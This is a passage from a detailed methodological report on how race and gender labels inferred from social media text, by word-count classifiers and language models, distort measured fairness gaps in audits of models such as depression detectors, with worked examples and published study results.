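The next table applies the model's accuracy for each group to the number of users in that group.

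| Self-reported race | Users | Share labelled correctly | Users labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,886 | 95.1% | 2,745 |
| Black | 339 | 49.8% | 169 |
| Hispanic/Latinx | 218 | 0.9% | 2 |
| Asian | 129 | 19.1% | 25 |
| All | 3,572 | 82.3% | 2,941 |

The total is slightly below the published 83.2%, which may have two digits swapped. White users account for 93% of the correct labels. The model correctly labelled 196 of the 686 users who are not White, or 29%. Labelling everyone White without reading the tweets would have been correct for 2,886 users, only 55 fewer than the model.

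The Hispanic and Asian figures are uncertain. In a second test of a unigram model with the same training data, the paper reports 15.0% for Hispanic users and 1.8% for Asian users, so one of its tables may have the two columns swapped. Either way, the model missed more than four in five users in each group.

Training a model on different data changes which users it mislabels. Wood-Doughty and colleagues repeated the test with the datasets they had built from profile descriptions.

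| Training data | All | White | Black | Hispanic/Latinx | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated users | 83.2% | 95.1% | 49.8% | 0.9% | 19.1% |
| Annotated and Heuristic-Filtered | 76.9% | 84.2% | 72.1% | 14.7% | 24.8% |
| Annotated and Class-Balanced | 74.6% | 81.1% | 68.7% | 20.1% | 30.1% |
| Class-Balanced only | 43.3% | 41.1% | 77.1% | 16.7% | 51.3% |

An auditor who chose the model with the best overall accuracy would pick the one in the first row, which has the lowest figure for each of the three smaller groups. The model in the last row has the highest figures for Black and Asian users, but it mislabels 59% of White users. Because most of the sample is White, its overall accuracy is about half that of the first model.

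To give each group equal weight, the researchers also tested the models on 452 users, 113 from each group. The model trained on annotated users got 40.9% right. The best unigram model got 50.9%, and the best model of any kind, which used DistilBERT and trained on the annotated and Class-Balanced data, got 52.6%. For that last model the paper prints a confusion table, shown here as percentages of each self-reported group. (The published cells add up to 50.8% correct, a little below the reported accuracy.)

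| Self-reported race | Inferred: White | Inferred: Black | Inferred: Hispanic/Latinx | Inferred: Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 16% | 14% | 19% |
| Black | 13% | 67% | 7% | 12% |
| Hispanic/Latinx | 31% | 16% | 26% | 27% |
| Asian | 25% | 9% | 7% | 59% |

The model recognises Black users best. It labels Hispanic users White or Asian slightly more often than Hispanic.

When the racial groups are the same size, 62% of the users labelled Black are Black. If the error rates were the same in the full survey panel, where 81% of users are White, that share would fall to 31%, and most of the users labelled Black would be White. The label would be correct for 91% of users labelled White, 11% of those labelled Hispanic/Latinx and 10% of those labelled Asian. A model tuned for such a panel would label more people White, so its other labels would be correct more often, but it would miss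 more members of the smaller groups.

### Gender

Gender is easier to infer than race, and a single accuracy figure is less misleading when the sample has about as many men as women. The classifier that Flekova and colleagues trained on users' stated gender was right for about 85% of Twitter users outside its training data, close to the accuracy of the crowd of readers in Nguyen and colleagues' guessing game. If a classifier labels 85% of each gender correctly and the sample is evenly split, then 85% of the users given each label are that gender. With the same classifier in a community that is 80% male, 59% of the users labeled female would be female.

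Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, used a language model to convert Reddit comments into lists of numbers, then trained simple classifiers on them, including logistic regression. These classifiers could often predict traits such as gender better than a naive guess. But accuracy varied between subreddits (Reddit's topic-based forums), and in a subreddit where one trait was predictable, others were not always predictable. An auditor therefore can't assume that a classifier tested in one subreddit will work as well in another.

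*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested gender inference on people's messages to chatbots after removing all explicit self-descriptions. Always guessing the more common gender gave an F1 of 0.52, weighted by the number of users of each gender, compared with 0.64 for a classifier trained for the task and 0.76 for a language model. For at least half of the users, the language model needed only the first 5% of the history, the smallest portion tested. On average it needed 21% of the history for men and 37% for women, so a test on short histories would probably label men correctly more often than women.

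### Language models with one post, one conversation or a whole history

Language models' accuracy depends heavily on how much text they see. In a side test to their content-ranking experiment, Pagan and colleagues asked three models to infer an author's traits from a single X post. The posts, written by the 1,000 YouGov respondents, averaged 92 characters.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the right race for 79% of the posts it answered, but 78.7% of the authors were White, so always answering "White" would have done as well. It correctly labelled 96% of White authors, 17% of Black authors, 22% of Hispanic authors and at most 3% of the other groups. Pagan and colleagues describe the results for everyone except White authors as near chance. That seems too harsh for Black authors, since Claude labelled 17% of them "Black" but at most 4% of White authors. One post can contain some evidence of its author's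 race, but usually far too little for an audit.

Claude was right about gender 69% of the time, while always answering "female" would have been right 54% of the time. The other two models, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused to label 76% to 99% of the posts, depending on the trait.

Claude's task was much harder because it had only a single post, while the unigram models had up to 200 or 3,200 tweets per user. Its result therefore doesn't show that it would do worse than a unigram model if both had the same post history.

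A conversation gives a model more text than a post, but may still not give it enough to infer race or gender accurately. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, 7,481 conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries who had reported their own demographics. Kimi scored 68.4 out of 100 for ethnicity, below the 73.2 it would have scored by always naming the largest group. For gender it scored 58.6, above the 49.8 it would have scored with the same strategy. The score is a version of F1 that equals the percentage of correct answers when every person gets exactly one label. Kimi chose the largest groups too often, for example by labelling too many people male. The researchers had switched off its step-by-step reasoning to save money, and it might have done better with reasoning on.

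They also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, as the models read the conversations. This tests whether a model represents a trait that it fails to name when asked. Classifiers trained on some of the later layers usually beat guessing, but even the best reached an F1 of only about 70 out of 100 when choosing between two equally common groups. The low scores from direct questions therefore do not seem to come mainly from models detecting a trait but not reporting it.

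Results are very different when a model reads a user's whole history, at least for sex. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 208 Reddit users who had written 93,591 comments in total. The users had stated their sex in their flair, a short tag next to the username, and the researchers removed comments that directly revealed it. When GPT-4o read each user's full history at once, it identified the sex of 93.8% of the users, although seven histories were too long for it to process. The researchers' own method, which first turns the comments into a network of linked facts about the user, was right for 88.5% and handled all 208 users.

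These figures need some caution because a sample with many more men than women would make a high score easy to get, and the paper shows the balance only in a chart. People who display their sex in a tag may also write about it more than others do. Still, 93.8% is far above the 69% that Claude achieved on single posts, and a follow-up test helps explain the gap. Khan and colleagues took 30 users whose age or sex their method had correctly inferred, deleted the comments it had cited as evidence, and ran it again. It was still right 73.3% of the time, so a long comment history often contains the same information in several places.

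Khan and colleagues did not test race, which may not improve as much with a longer history. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar had up to 3,200 tweets per user, and their unigram model still got only 55.5% right with four equal groups. But much stronger models than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are available in late 2026, and newer models may detect clues in a long history that word counts miss.

Other high scores for language models are based on more than text. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, GPT-4o got the gender right for 78% of 1,384 survey respondents with the best instruction, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, did so for 79%. Both models could see names and profile photos as well as tweets. With a differently worded instruction, o3's accuracy fell to 59%. Names also help models infer race. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from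 Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports that language models given voters' names reached up to 84.7% accuracy on balanced samples.

Auditors also have to check what the researchers behind such figures counted as correct. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, annotators judged race from selfies. A model given the same photos can score well by matching the annotators' judgments of appearance, even if the users would describe themselves differently.

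## How wrong labels change a measured gap

A wrong label moves a user's result into another group's average. If a demographic classifier labels a Black user White, the depression detector's success or failure with that user counts towards the average for White users. The effect on the measured gap depends on which users the classifier mislabels.

### Errors unrelated to the result

If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to how well the audited model works, the Black users it labels White and the White users it labels Black have the same results, on average, as other users of their own race.

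Write m₁ and m₂ for the true rates of two groups (their recall, for example) and p₁ and p₂ for the purities of the two inferred labels. A share p₁ of the users with label 1 belong to group 1, and the rest belong to group 2. The auditor therefore measures

rate for label 1 = p₁m₁ + (1 − p₁)m₂

rate for label 2 = p₂m₂ + (1 − p₂)m₁

Subtracting one from the other gives

measured gap = (p₁ + p₂ − 1) × (m₁ − m₂)

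or, in words, (purity of group 1 + purity of group 2 − 1) × true gap.

Say a detector finds 60% of depressed Black users and 80% of depressed White users, and the label purities are 0.60 for "Black" and 0.95 for "White". The auditor measures a recall of 0.60 × 60% + 0.40 × 80% = 68% for users labelled Black, and 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 60% = 79% for users labelled White. The true gap is multiplied by 0.60 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.55, so a 20-point gap is measured as 11 points.

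The factor can't exceed 1, so errors of this kind never create or enlarge a gap between two groups. If the classifier assigns labels at random, each group's purity equals its share of the sample. The purities then add up to 1, so the measured gap is zero.

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves the same relation and uses it to train fair models on unreliable labels. The method tightens the limit on the measured gap by the same factor. With the purities above, the measured gap must stay below 2.75 points to keep the true gap below 5. An auditor who applied the 5-point limit to the measured gap would pass a detector with a true gap of 9 points.

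For recall, the auditor must use the purities among true cases, because recall leaves out everyone without the condition. In the earlier example, where a classifier correctly labelled 80% of both the 500 Black and the 1,000 White users, the purities were 67% and 89%, which gives a factor of 0.56. If 10% of the Black users and 30% of the White users are depressed, there are 50 and 300 true cases. The label "Black" then covers 40 of the depressed Black users and 60 of the depressed White users, a purity of 40%. The purity of "White" is 96%, and the factor falls to 0.36. A 20-point gap in recall would be measured as 7 points, rather than the 11 points implied by the overall purities. For the false positive rate, the auditor needs the purities among people without the condition.

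Two classifiers with equal accuracy can shrink a measured gap by different amounts. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) found that the best classifier for measuring a recall gap is sometimes the one that spreads its errors most unevenly between the groups. Suppose there are 100 Black and 900 White users among the true cases, and a classifier mislabels the race of 50 of them. If it labels 50 Black users White, the group labeled Black is 100% Black and the group labeled White is 95% White, so a 20-point gap looks like 19. If it labels 50 White users Black, the group labeled Black is only 67% Black and the group labeled White is 100% White, so the same gap looks like 13. When Black users are the smaller group, labeling some of them White shrinks the measured gap less than labeling the same number of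 White users Black.

### Errors related to the result

In a simple comparison, labelling errors that are unrelated to the result can only make a gap look smaller, but errors that depend on the result can shift it in any direction. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call it a widespread misconception that labelling errors always make differences look smaller.

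Suppose half of Black users and a tenth of White users write in a certain style. The audited model is right for 50% of people who write in this style and 80% of everyone else. Its true accuracy is 65% for Black users (halfway between 50% and 80%) and 77% for White users (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 80%), a gap of 12 points.

Now suppose the demographic classifier relies only on style, and labels everyone who writes in that style Black and everyone else White. The auditor measures an accuracy of 50% for "Black" and 80% for "White", a gap of 30 points. If the groups are the same size, the purities are 83% for "Black" and 64% for "White", and the shrinkage formula predicts a gap of 6 points.

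The formula fails because the mislabelled users are not typical of their group. The Black users whom the classifier labels White are those for whom the model works well, and the White users whom it labels Black are those for whom the model works badly, so every error widens the measured gap. The 30-point figure accurately measures the gap between two styles of writing, which might be what an auditor interested in dialect needs, but it overstates the gap between Black and White users.

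Auditors can also mismeasure a gap when they infer race from an address. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical lender that approves everyone from a rich neighbourhood and nobody from a poor one. One racial group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood, and the other 70% of the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, but an auditor who assigns everyone the majority race of their neighbourhood gets 100% and 0%. In another example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, and the auditor measures a gap of 46 percentage points when the true gap is 10.

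Chen and colleagues also worked out when hard labels overstate a gap. Applied to a model that works better for White users than for Black users, the measured gap is too large if all of these hold, at least one of them strictly:

- Black users labelled Black have results no better than those of other Black users.
- White users labelled White have results at least as good as those of other White users.
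- Among users labelled White, Black users have results at least as good as those of White users.
- Among users labelled Black, White users have results no better than those of Black users.

If all four comparisons go the other way, the measured gap is too small. If they are mixed, whether the gap is too large or too small depends on how large each difference is and how many people it affects. In the style example, the first two comparisons hold strictly and the last two are ties.

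Real cases are often mixed. Chen and colleagues guessed applicants' race from their neighbourhood alone in about 17 million US mortgage applications that also recorded it. The gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants were larger with the guessed race than with the recorded race. Only the first condition clearly held. Lenders approved Black and Hispanic applicants less often if they lived in areas dominated by their own group, where the method identified them correctly, and this effect outweighed the others.

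Labelling errors can also create a gap. Awasthi and colleagues prove that an auditor who labels users with even the most accurate possible classifier can measure a gap of 100 points when the true gap is zero. Suppose that among people without depression, all Black users and no White users write in a certain style. Among people with depression, half of each group do. A detector that flags everyone who writes in this style has a recall of 50% for both groups. If most users are not depressed, style is the best available clue to race. But an auditor who labels users by style would measure a recall of 100% for users labelled Black and 0% for users labelled White.

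The auditor also cannot detect this from the audit data. Awasthi and colleagues show that for any audited model except the best possible one, two populations can look identical to the auditor even though the true gap is zero in one and 100 points in the other. To tell the two populations apart, the auditor needs data on at least some people whose race, true condition and result are all known.

### Two models that read the same posts

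The shrinkage formula assumes that, among people of the same group and the same true condition, the audited model's decision is independent of the inferred label. According to Awasthi and colleagues, this would hold if the two models used unrelated information or if the demographic classifier made its mistakes at random. A text-based audit usually meets neither condition, because both models use the same posts.

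If a depression detector was trained mostly on White users' text, it may misclassify people who write in African-American English. Black users who write this way are also the easiest for a text-based race classifier to identify. The classifier is more likely to label Black users as White if they write more like the detector's training data, and the detector's better results for them then raise the White average.

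The amount of text a person has written could also affect the measured gap. A unigram model tends to label people White if they have written little besides common words, and their text also gives a depression detector little evidence. If the detector misses more of the depressed users in this group, the recall measured for "White" falls. This error could hide a real disadvantage for Black users, while the dialect error exaggerates it, so an auditor can't assume that using the same text to infer race and detect depression always enlarges the gap.

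*Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) shows how badly a measured gap can be distorted when the information used to infer race also predicts the outcome. A classifier guessed the race of 30,162 people in census records from details such as occupation, family relationship and capital gains, which also predict income among people of the same race, age, education and sex. Kurbucz then used the classifier's full probabilities to estimate racial differences in the chance of a high income. Of three combinations of these differences, one estimate was close to the truth and the other two were about seven times too large. The classifier also had the least information about race for those two combinations, which magnified the error.

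One possible remedy is to give each model different posts by the same person. A single unusual post, such as one full of slang, then can't change both the inferred label and the detector's decision, but habits that run through everything a person writes can still affect both.

Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, measured how stable such habits are on Reddit. They trained a model on about 5,000 words of each user's older comments and used it to match newer comments to their authors. With 16 candidates, it was right about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from people returning to the same topics, but topics can also influence both the demographic classifier and the audited model.

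Wyss and Overdorf then removed the true author from the candidates, so the model had to pick someone else. It tended to pick a person who shared the author's gender, generation or status as a native or non-native English speaker, even for comments close to the author's usual style. They did not test race, but the result suggests that the features of a person's writing that persist from post to post carry demographic information.

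Using separate posts can leave the measured gap exaggerated or make it too small. In the style example, the gap would still be 30 points if each person always wrote in the same style. If each user's style in the second set of posts were unrelated to their style in the first, apart from the difference between the groups, the errors would be unrelated to the result. With groups of equal size, the measured gap would then fall to 6 points, half the true 12.

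### Several groups

With more than two groups, each inferred label can contain people from all of them. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the general formula:

measured value for label j = Σ_k (n_kj / N_j) × β_k

Here β_k is the true value for group k, n_kj is the number of people from group k who get label j, and N_j is the total number of people with label j. The measured value for a label is the average of the groups' true values, weighted by each group's share of the people with that label. With two groups, this gives the two equations that begin the derivation above.

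The next table shows how much wrong labels inferred from text can change a measured gap. It combines the published error rates of the DistilBERT model that Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested on survey participants with the racial make-up of the survey panel and invented recalls for a depression detector. It assumes that depression is equally common in every group and that the model's errors are unrelated to the detector's result.

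| | True recall | Recall measured with inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 60% | 73% |
| Hispanic/Latinx | 60% | 77% |
| Asian | 80% | 77% |
| White | 80% | 79% |

The 20-point gap in recall between Black and White users shrinks to 6 points, and the equally large gap between Hispanic and White users shrinks to 2. Black and Hispanic users have the same true recall but appear 4 points apart, because the group labeled Hispanic includes more White users than the group labeled Black. Hispanic and Asian users appear to have the same recall despite a true gap of 20 points. With several groups, even labeling errors unrelated to the result can create a gap between two groups that have none.

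Auditors sometimes merge small groups into "people of color". This removes some errors, because a Hispanic user labelled Black or Asian is still in the right category. The same DistilBERT model labelled 26% of Hispanic users correctly, but it labelled 69% of them Hispanic, Black or Asian.

Merging groups also averages their results, which can hide differences between them. If recall is 60% for Black users, 90% for Asian users and 80% for White users, a merged group with equal numbers of Black and Asian users has a recall of 75%. That is 5 points below the recall for White users, but recall for Black users is 20 points below it and recall for Asian users is 10 points above it. If three quarters of the merged group were Asian, its recall would be 82.5% and the gap would reverse, even though the detector had not changed.

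The classifier affects this mix. Suppose the sample has equal numbers of Black and Asian users, and the classifier finds 80% of the Black users but only 20% of the Asian users. If we ignore any White users it includes by mistake, the group labelled "people of color" would be 80% Black, and its measured recall would be 66% instead of 75%.

### Car insurance in North Carolina

Many audits use regression, which can compare groups while holding other factors constant. Xin and colleagues tested how inferred labels affect such an audit, using data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They matched each voter to the average monthly price of car insurance for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. They then inferred each voter's race with an extension of BISG that also uses first names.

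The next table shows how many more dollars a month each group paid than White voters did. The middle column gives the result of applying the mixture formula to the gaps for self-reported race.

| | Self-reported race | Mixture formula | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

According to the formula, every gap should shrink. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were White, so their average price should be $2.08 above that of actual White voters. The average for voters labelled White should be $0.37 above that of actual White voters, partly because 11% of those labelled White were Black. The measured Black–White gap should therefore be $1.71. But Xin and colleagues measured a gap of $3.42 using inferred race, twice the formula's result and 29% above the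 true gap. The Asian and Hispanic gaps did shrink, but by less than the formula implies.

The extra distortion comes from location, which influences both the price and the inferred label. The method tends to assign people to the group that dominates their area. Among ZIP codes of equal size, those with 100 more Black voters had about 122 more "Black" labels. (The paper's definition of this error has the opposite sign, but its published averages are consistent with this interpretation.) In a text audit, shared posts play the same role as ZIP codes do here.

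Controlling for other factors did not remove the error in the Black gap. After Xin and colleagues adjusted for age and gender, the Asian and Hispanic gaps were almost the same with inferred as with self-reported race, but the Black gap was still 28% too large with inferred race. When they also adjusted for each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, it was 31% too large.

### Reducing probabilities to a hard label

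Even a well-calibrated classifier can distort a gap if the auditor converts its probabilities to hard labels. Kurbucz proves that the conversion leaves the gap undistorted only if the discarded information is uncorrelated with the information that remains, and the two were correlated in all of the paper's simulations and real datasets. With several groups, the conversion can distort some gaps much more than others.

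Kurbucz tested this on the voter turnout of 464,700 people in one North Carolina county. The race probabilities came from a national list that gives the racial make-up of people with each surname. The next table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group's turnout and that of White voters in the same precinct.

| | Self-reported race | Full probabilities | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
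| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |

Hard labels shrank the measured Hispanic and Asian gaps by 18% and the Black gap by 47%. Using the full probabilities gave estimates close to the two large gaps but a worse estimate than hard labels for the small one, probably because a national surname list is not perfectly calibrated for one county. Surnames suit this method unusually well because they barely predicted turnout among people of the same race and precinct, whereas a person's posts may well predict a depression detector's output.

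Hard labels can also make a wrong result look precise. Kurbucz simulated 8,000 people in four groups, so the true differences were known. Researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the comparison hardest to estimate, intervals based on the full probabilities contained the true value 95% of the time. Intervals based on hard labels were 39% narrower and contained it only 1% of the time. A larger sample makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the same wrong value.

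### What random flipping leaves out

Some researchers simulate a demographic classifier's errors by changing correct labels at random. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, did this with an algorithm that selects tweets for a summary and guarantees men and women a set number of places. They used 488 tweets about the #MeToo movement. Annotators had judged each user's gender from names and profile descriptions. The researchers reversed the gender label on 10%, 20% or 30% of the tweets and ran the algorithm 100 times at each error rate. They then used the original labels to count how many selected tweets were by women.

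The summarization algorithm was supposed to choose 25 tweets by women and 25 by men. On average, it chose 27 by women when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 29 when 20% or 30% were wrong. Without the fairness rule it chose 30, so random errors mostly weakened the rule. The quality of the summaries, measured by their overlap with summaries written by people, hardly changed.

*When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (2023) describes a similar experiment with 14 algorithms. The researchers reversed people's recorded sex with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, trained the algorithms on the altered data, and measured bias using the original labels.

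Both experiments test how well an algorithm works with wrong labels, but the researchers had the original labels when they measured fairness. An auditor of social media users often has only inferred labels. Randomly flipping labels also gives everyone in a group the same chance of a wrong label, whatever they write. A real text classifier is more likely to mislabel women who write about politics or technology, for example, and a summarisation algorithm that chooses tweets by their words may also treat those women differently.

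In the style example, if the two groups are the same size, the classifier mislabels 30% of users (half of the Black users and a tenth of the White users). These errors make the true gap of 12 points look like 30 points, whereas reversing 30% of the labels at random would make it look like 5.

Real classifiers with similar accuracy also give different measured gaps. Awasthi and colleagues trained seven gender classifiers on census data and used each to audit a model that predicts high income. The true gap in recall between men and women was 11.5 points. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 82.7% to 84.5%, but the gaps measured with their labels ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points. The least accurate classifier gave the closest estimate, 12.0 points.

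## What happens when only high-confidence users are kept

To reduce labeling errors, auditors often leave out users the demographic classifier is unsure about. A high-confidence filter keeps a user only if the classifier assigns one group a probability above a cut-off, such as 0.95. The remaining labels should contain fewer errors, but the remaining users may not be typical of their groups.

### The case for the filter

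Purer labels shrink the measured gap less. In the earlier example, where labelling errors were unrelated to the detector's results, purities of 0.60 and 0.95 made a 20-point gap look like 11 points. If a filter raised the purities to 0.95 and 0.98, the same gap would look like 19 points.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, tested the effect of confidence cut-offs on audits of online advertising. The auditor shows two ads to the same audience, half of it labelled Black and half White, and checks whether the platform delivers one of the ads to relatively fewer Black people. They labelled North Carolina voters with BISG and simulated platforms with different amounts of bias. With a cut-off of 0.5, 47% of the people labelled Black were White, and the auditor missed some levels of real bias because they looked too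 small to be statistically significant. With a cut-off of 0.7, the share of White people fell to 38% and the auditor missed fewer biases. It missed fewer still with a cut-off of 0.9. They therefore recommend a high cut-off, as long as enough people remain for the statistics.

In their simulation, they assumed that the platform's bias depends on people's true race and is unrelated to the labelling errors. Under that assumption, the errors can only hide a bias, so removing them helps. The auditor of an ad platform also chooses the audience, so with a strict filter they mainly have to search through more voters. An auditor of a depression detector wants to know how the detector performs on the users in the dataset, and can't replace the ones the filter drops.

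Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, tested this kind of filter on 6.4 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. A company that sells voter data had estimated the probability of each race for every voter. The most probable label was right for 84.4% of them. Keeping only voters whose most probable label had a probability of at least 0.8 raised this to 92.8%, but dropped 32.1% of the voters. Without the filter, the labels already counted 28% fewer Black voters than there were, and the filter made the undercount worse. A filter on text-based labels works the same way, although the company's estimates did not come from social media posts.

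### When a probability of 0.95 is wrong

The classifier must be calibrated for a cut-off of 0.95 to ensure that at least 95% of the labels are correct. A classifier is calibrated if about 95% of the users it gives a 0.95 probability of belonging to a group do belong to it, and likewise for every other probability. A classifier can be far from calibrated, especially if it counts the same evidence several times.

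Suppose a user has written 40 words that are each 1.1 times as common among Black users as among White users, and the classifier starts from even odds. If it treats the words as independent, it multiplies the odds by 1.1 forty times. This gives odds of about 45 to 1 that the user is Black, or a probability of 0.978, so the user passes a 0.95 filter. One such word alone would move the probability only from 0.50 to 0.52.

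But words tend to appear together, because a person who writes about a sport or a television series uses much of its vocabulary. Suppose the 40 words belong to eight topics, and everyone who writes about a topic uses all five of its words. The user has then supplied eight pieces of evidence, not 40, so the correct odds are 1.1⁸, or 2.1 to 1, a probability of 0.68.

This method of multiplying the odds is called naive Bayes. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) describes its probabilities as particularly poor because the assumption of independence is unrealistic. BISG makes the same assumption. As Xin and colleagues explain, it treats surname and address as unrelated among people of the same race. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) gives reasons why this is often false. For example, relatives live near each other, and Indian and Chinese Americans, whom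 the census places in the same racial category, have different surnames and live in different areas.

Logistic regression, the method behind most of the text classifiers described so far, sets all its weights at once, so it can divide the weight among words that usually occur together. It can still be overconfident, for example if it has fitted coincidences in the training data. A model that uses raw word counts also becomes more confident as a user writes more. The three-word toy model gave its example user a 54% probability of being Black. If that user wrote three times as much with the same mix of words, the probability would rise to 93%, even though nine uses of "smh" may reflect a single habit.

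Calibration can also fail when the mix of users changes. If each group writes as it did before, the correct odds in a new sample are

new odds = old odds × (group's odds in the new sample / group's odds in the old sample)

Suppose a classifier is calibrated on equal numbers of Black and White users, and an auditor applies it to a sample that is 10% Black. If the classifier gives a user a 0.95 probability of being Black, that means odds of 19 to 1. But the odds that a random user is Black are now 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds are 19 to 9, and only 68% of the users with a stated probability of 0.95 would be Black. For White users, the stated probability is too low, and 0.95 should be 0.994.

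The same problem arises within a single sample when an audit measures recall, because recall is calculated only over people who have the condition. In an earlier example, a third of all users but only a seventh of the depressed users were Black. If depression did not change how people in each group write, a 0.95 probability of being Black that was correct for users in general should be 0.86 for depressed users.

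Language also changes over time. Jaidka, Chhaya and Ungar (2018), in *Diachronic degradation of language models*, studied 554 US Twitter users who had stated their gender in a survey. They trained gender classifiers on the users' posts from one year between 2011 and 2015 and tested them on posts from the other years. Accuracy was about 7% to 12% lower than on posts from the same year, even though the platform and the people were the same. In 2011, writing about government or money predicted that a user was a man, and writing about proms or hairstyles predicted that a user was a woman. By 2015, none of these topics was a significant predictor. The study measured accuracy rather than calibration, but a classifier with the 2011 weights would still use these topics to predict gender.

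A researcher can correct the probabilities with a sample of people whose group is known. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026), a medical paper, does this for naive Bayes with a method called beta calibration. It replaces each probability p with a new probability p′ such that

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a log(p) + b log(1 − p) + c

and chooses a, b and c to fit the known cases. In the forty-word example, the right values would be a = 0.2, b = −0.2 and c = 0, which turn 0.978 into 0.68. The constant c multiplies all the odds by the same factor, which is the correction needed when the mix of groups changes. But the known cases must resemble the users in the audit, and auditors who infer race from text usually do so because they have no such cases.

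Keeping only confident predictions may not raise accuracy for every group, even when it raises average accuracy. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained classifiers on five datasets of images and text and kept only the most confident predictions. Average accuracy rose on all five. However, on a task that involved recognising hair colour in celebrity photos, accuracy fell for the group that had the lowest accuracy to begin with. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, keeping the more confident half of the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the lowest-accuracy group, but from 77% to 95% for the next lowest.

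Jones and colleagues chose datasets where models are known to learn shortcuts, such as using a person's gender to guess their hair colour. People who don't fit the shortcut get confident wrong predictions. None of the five tasks involved inferring race, but a text classifier could fail in the same way. If a Black user's posts closely resemble those of White users in the training data, the classifier may assign that user a 0.98 probability of being White, and no cut-off below 0.98 would remove the error.

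### Which users the filter drops

Keeping only high-confidence users can distort the measured gap between groups even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 users, each Black or White, and the classifier gives each user one of three probabilities of being Black. A detector's flag rate differs across these three bands, but within each band it is the same for Black and White users.

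| Probability of being Black | Users | Black users | White users | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 700 | 14 | 686 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.97 | 100 | 97 | 3 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 211 | 789 | 8.5% |

The true rate for Black users is (14 × 5% + 100 × 10% + 97 × 30%) / 211, or 18.9%. For White users it is 5.7%, so the true gap is 13.1 points.

With a 0.95 filter, the auditor labels the top 100 users Black and the bottom 700 White, and drops the 200 in the middle. The measured rates are 30% and 5%, a gap of 25 points, almost twice the true gap. The Black and White labels are 97% and 98% correct, so the shrinkage formula would predict a gap of 12.5 points, very close to the truth. But the filter dropped 100 of the 211 Black users (47%) and only 100 of the 789 White users (13%). Nearly all the Black users still labeled Black belong to the part of the group that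 the detector flags most.

Keeping everyone would have given a smaller error. The measured gap would have been 11.7 points if the auditor had labelled all 200 users in the middle as Black, and 23.9 points if the auditor had labelled them all as White. Trying several cut-offs would not reveal the problem, because every cut-off from 0.50 to 0.96 drops the same 200 users and gives the same 25-point gap.

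The filter can also hide part of a gap. If the detector flagged 30% of the users in the middle and 10% of those at the top, the true rates would be 19.1% for Black users and 8.2% for White users, a gap of 11 points. The auditor would measure 10% and 5%, a gap of only 5 points. This could happen if the detector worked worst for people who mix writing styles.

Filters tend to drop more people from smaller groups because a calibrated classifier needs more evidence to assign someone to them. Suppose 10% of users are Black, 90% are White, and the filter requires 95% confidence. The evidence has to multiply the odds of being Black by 171 to reach that threshold, but the odds of being White by only 2.1. If words are independent and each changes the odds by a factor of 1.1, a Black user needs 54 such words and a White user needs eight. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which examines AI systems that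 abstain when they are unsure, also notes that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. A language model that declines to label some users can have the same effect as a filter, though the auditor can't set the cut-off.

In North Carolina, the voters who were hardest to identify differed systematically from the rest of their group. Dong and colleagues point out that methods using location favour the group that dominates an area, so filtering loses Black voters in places where they are a small minority, which may also be where they face the most discrimination. When race is inferred from text, filtering instead loses Black users whose interests or style are unusual for the group. The audited model may treat these users more like White users than it treats other Black users, in which case dropping them enlarges the measured gap.

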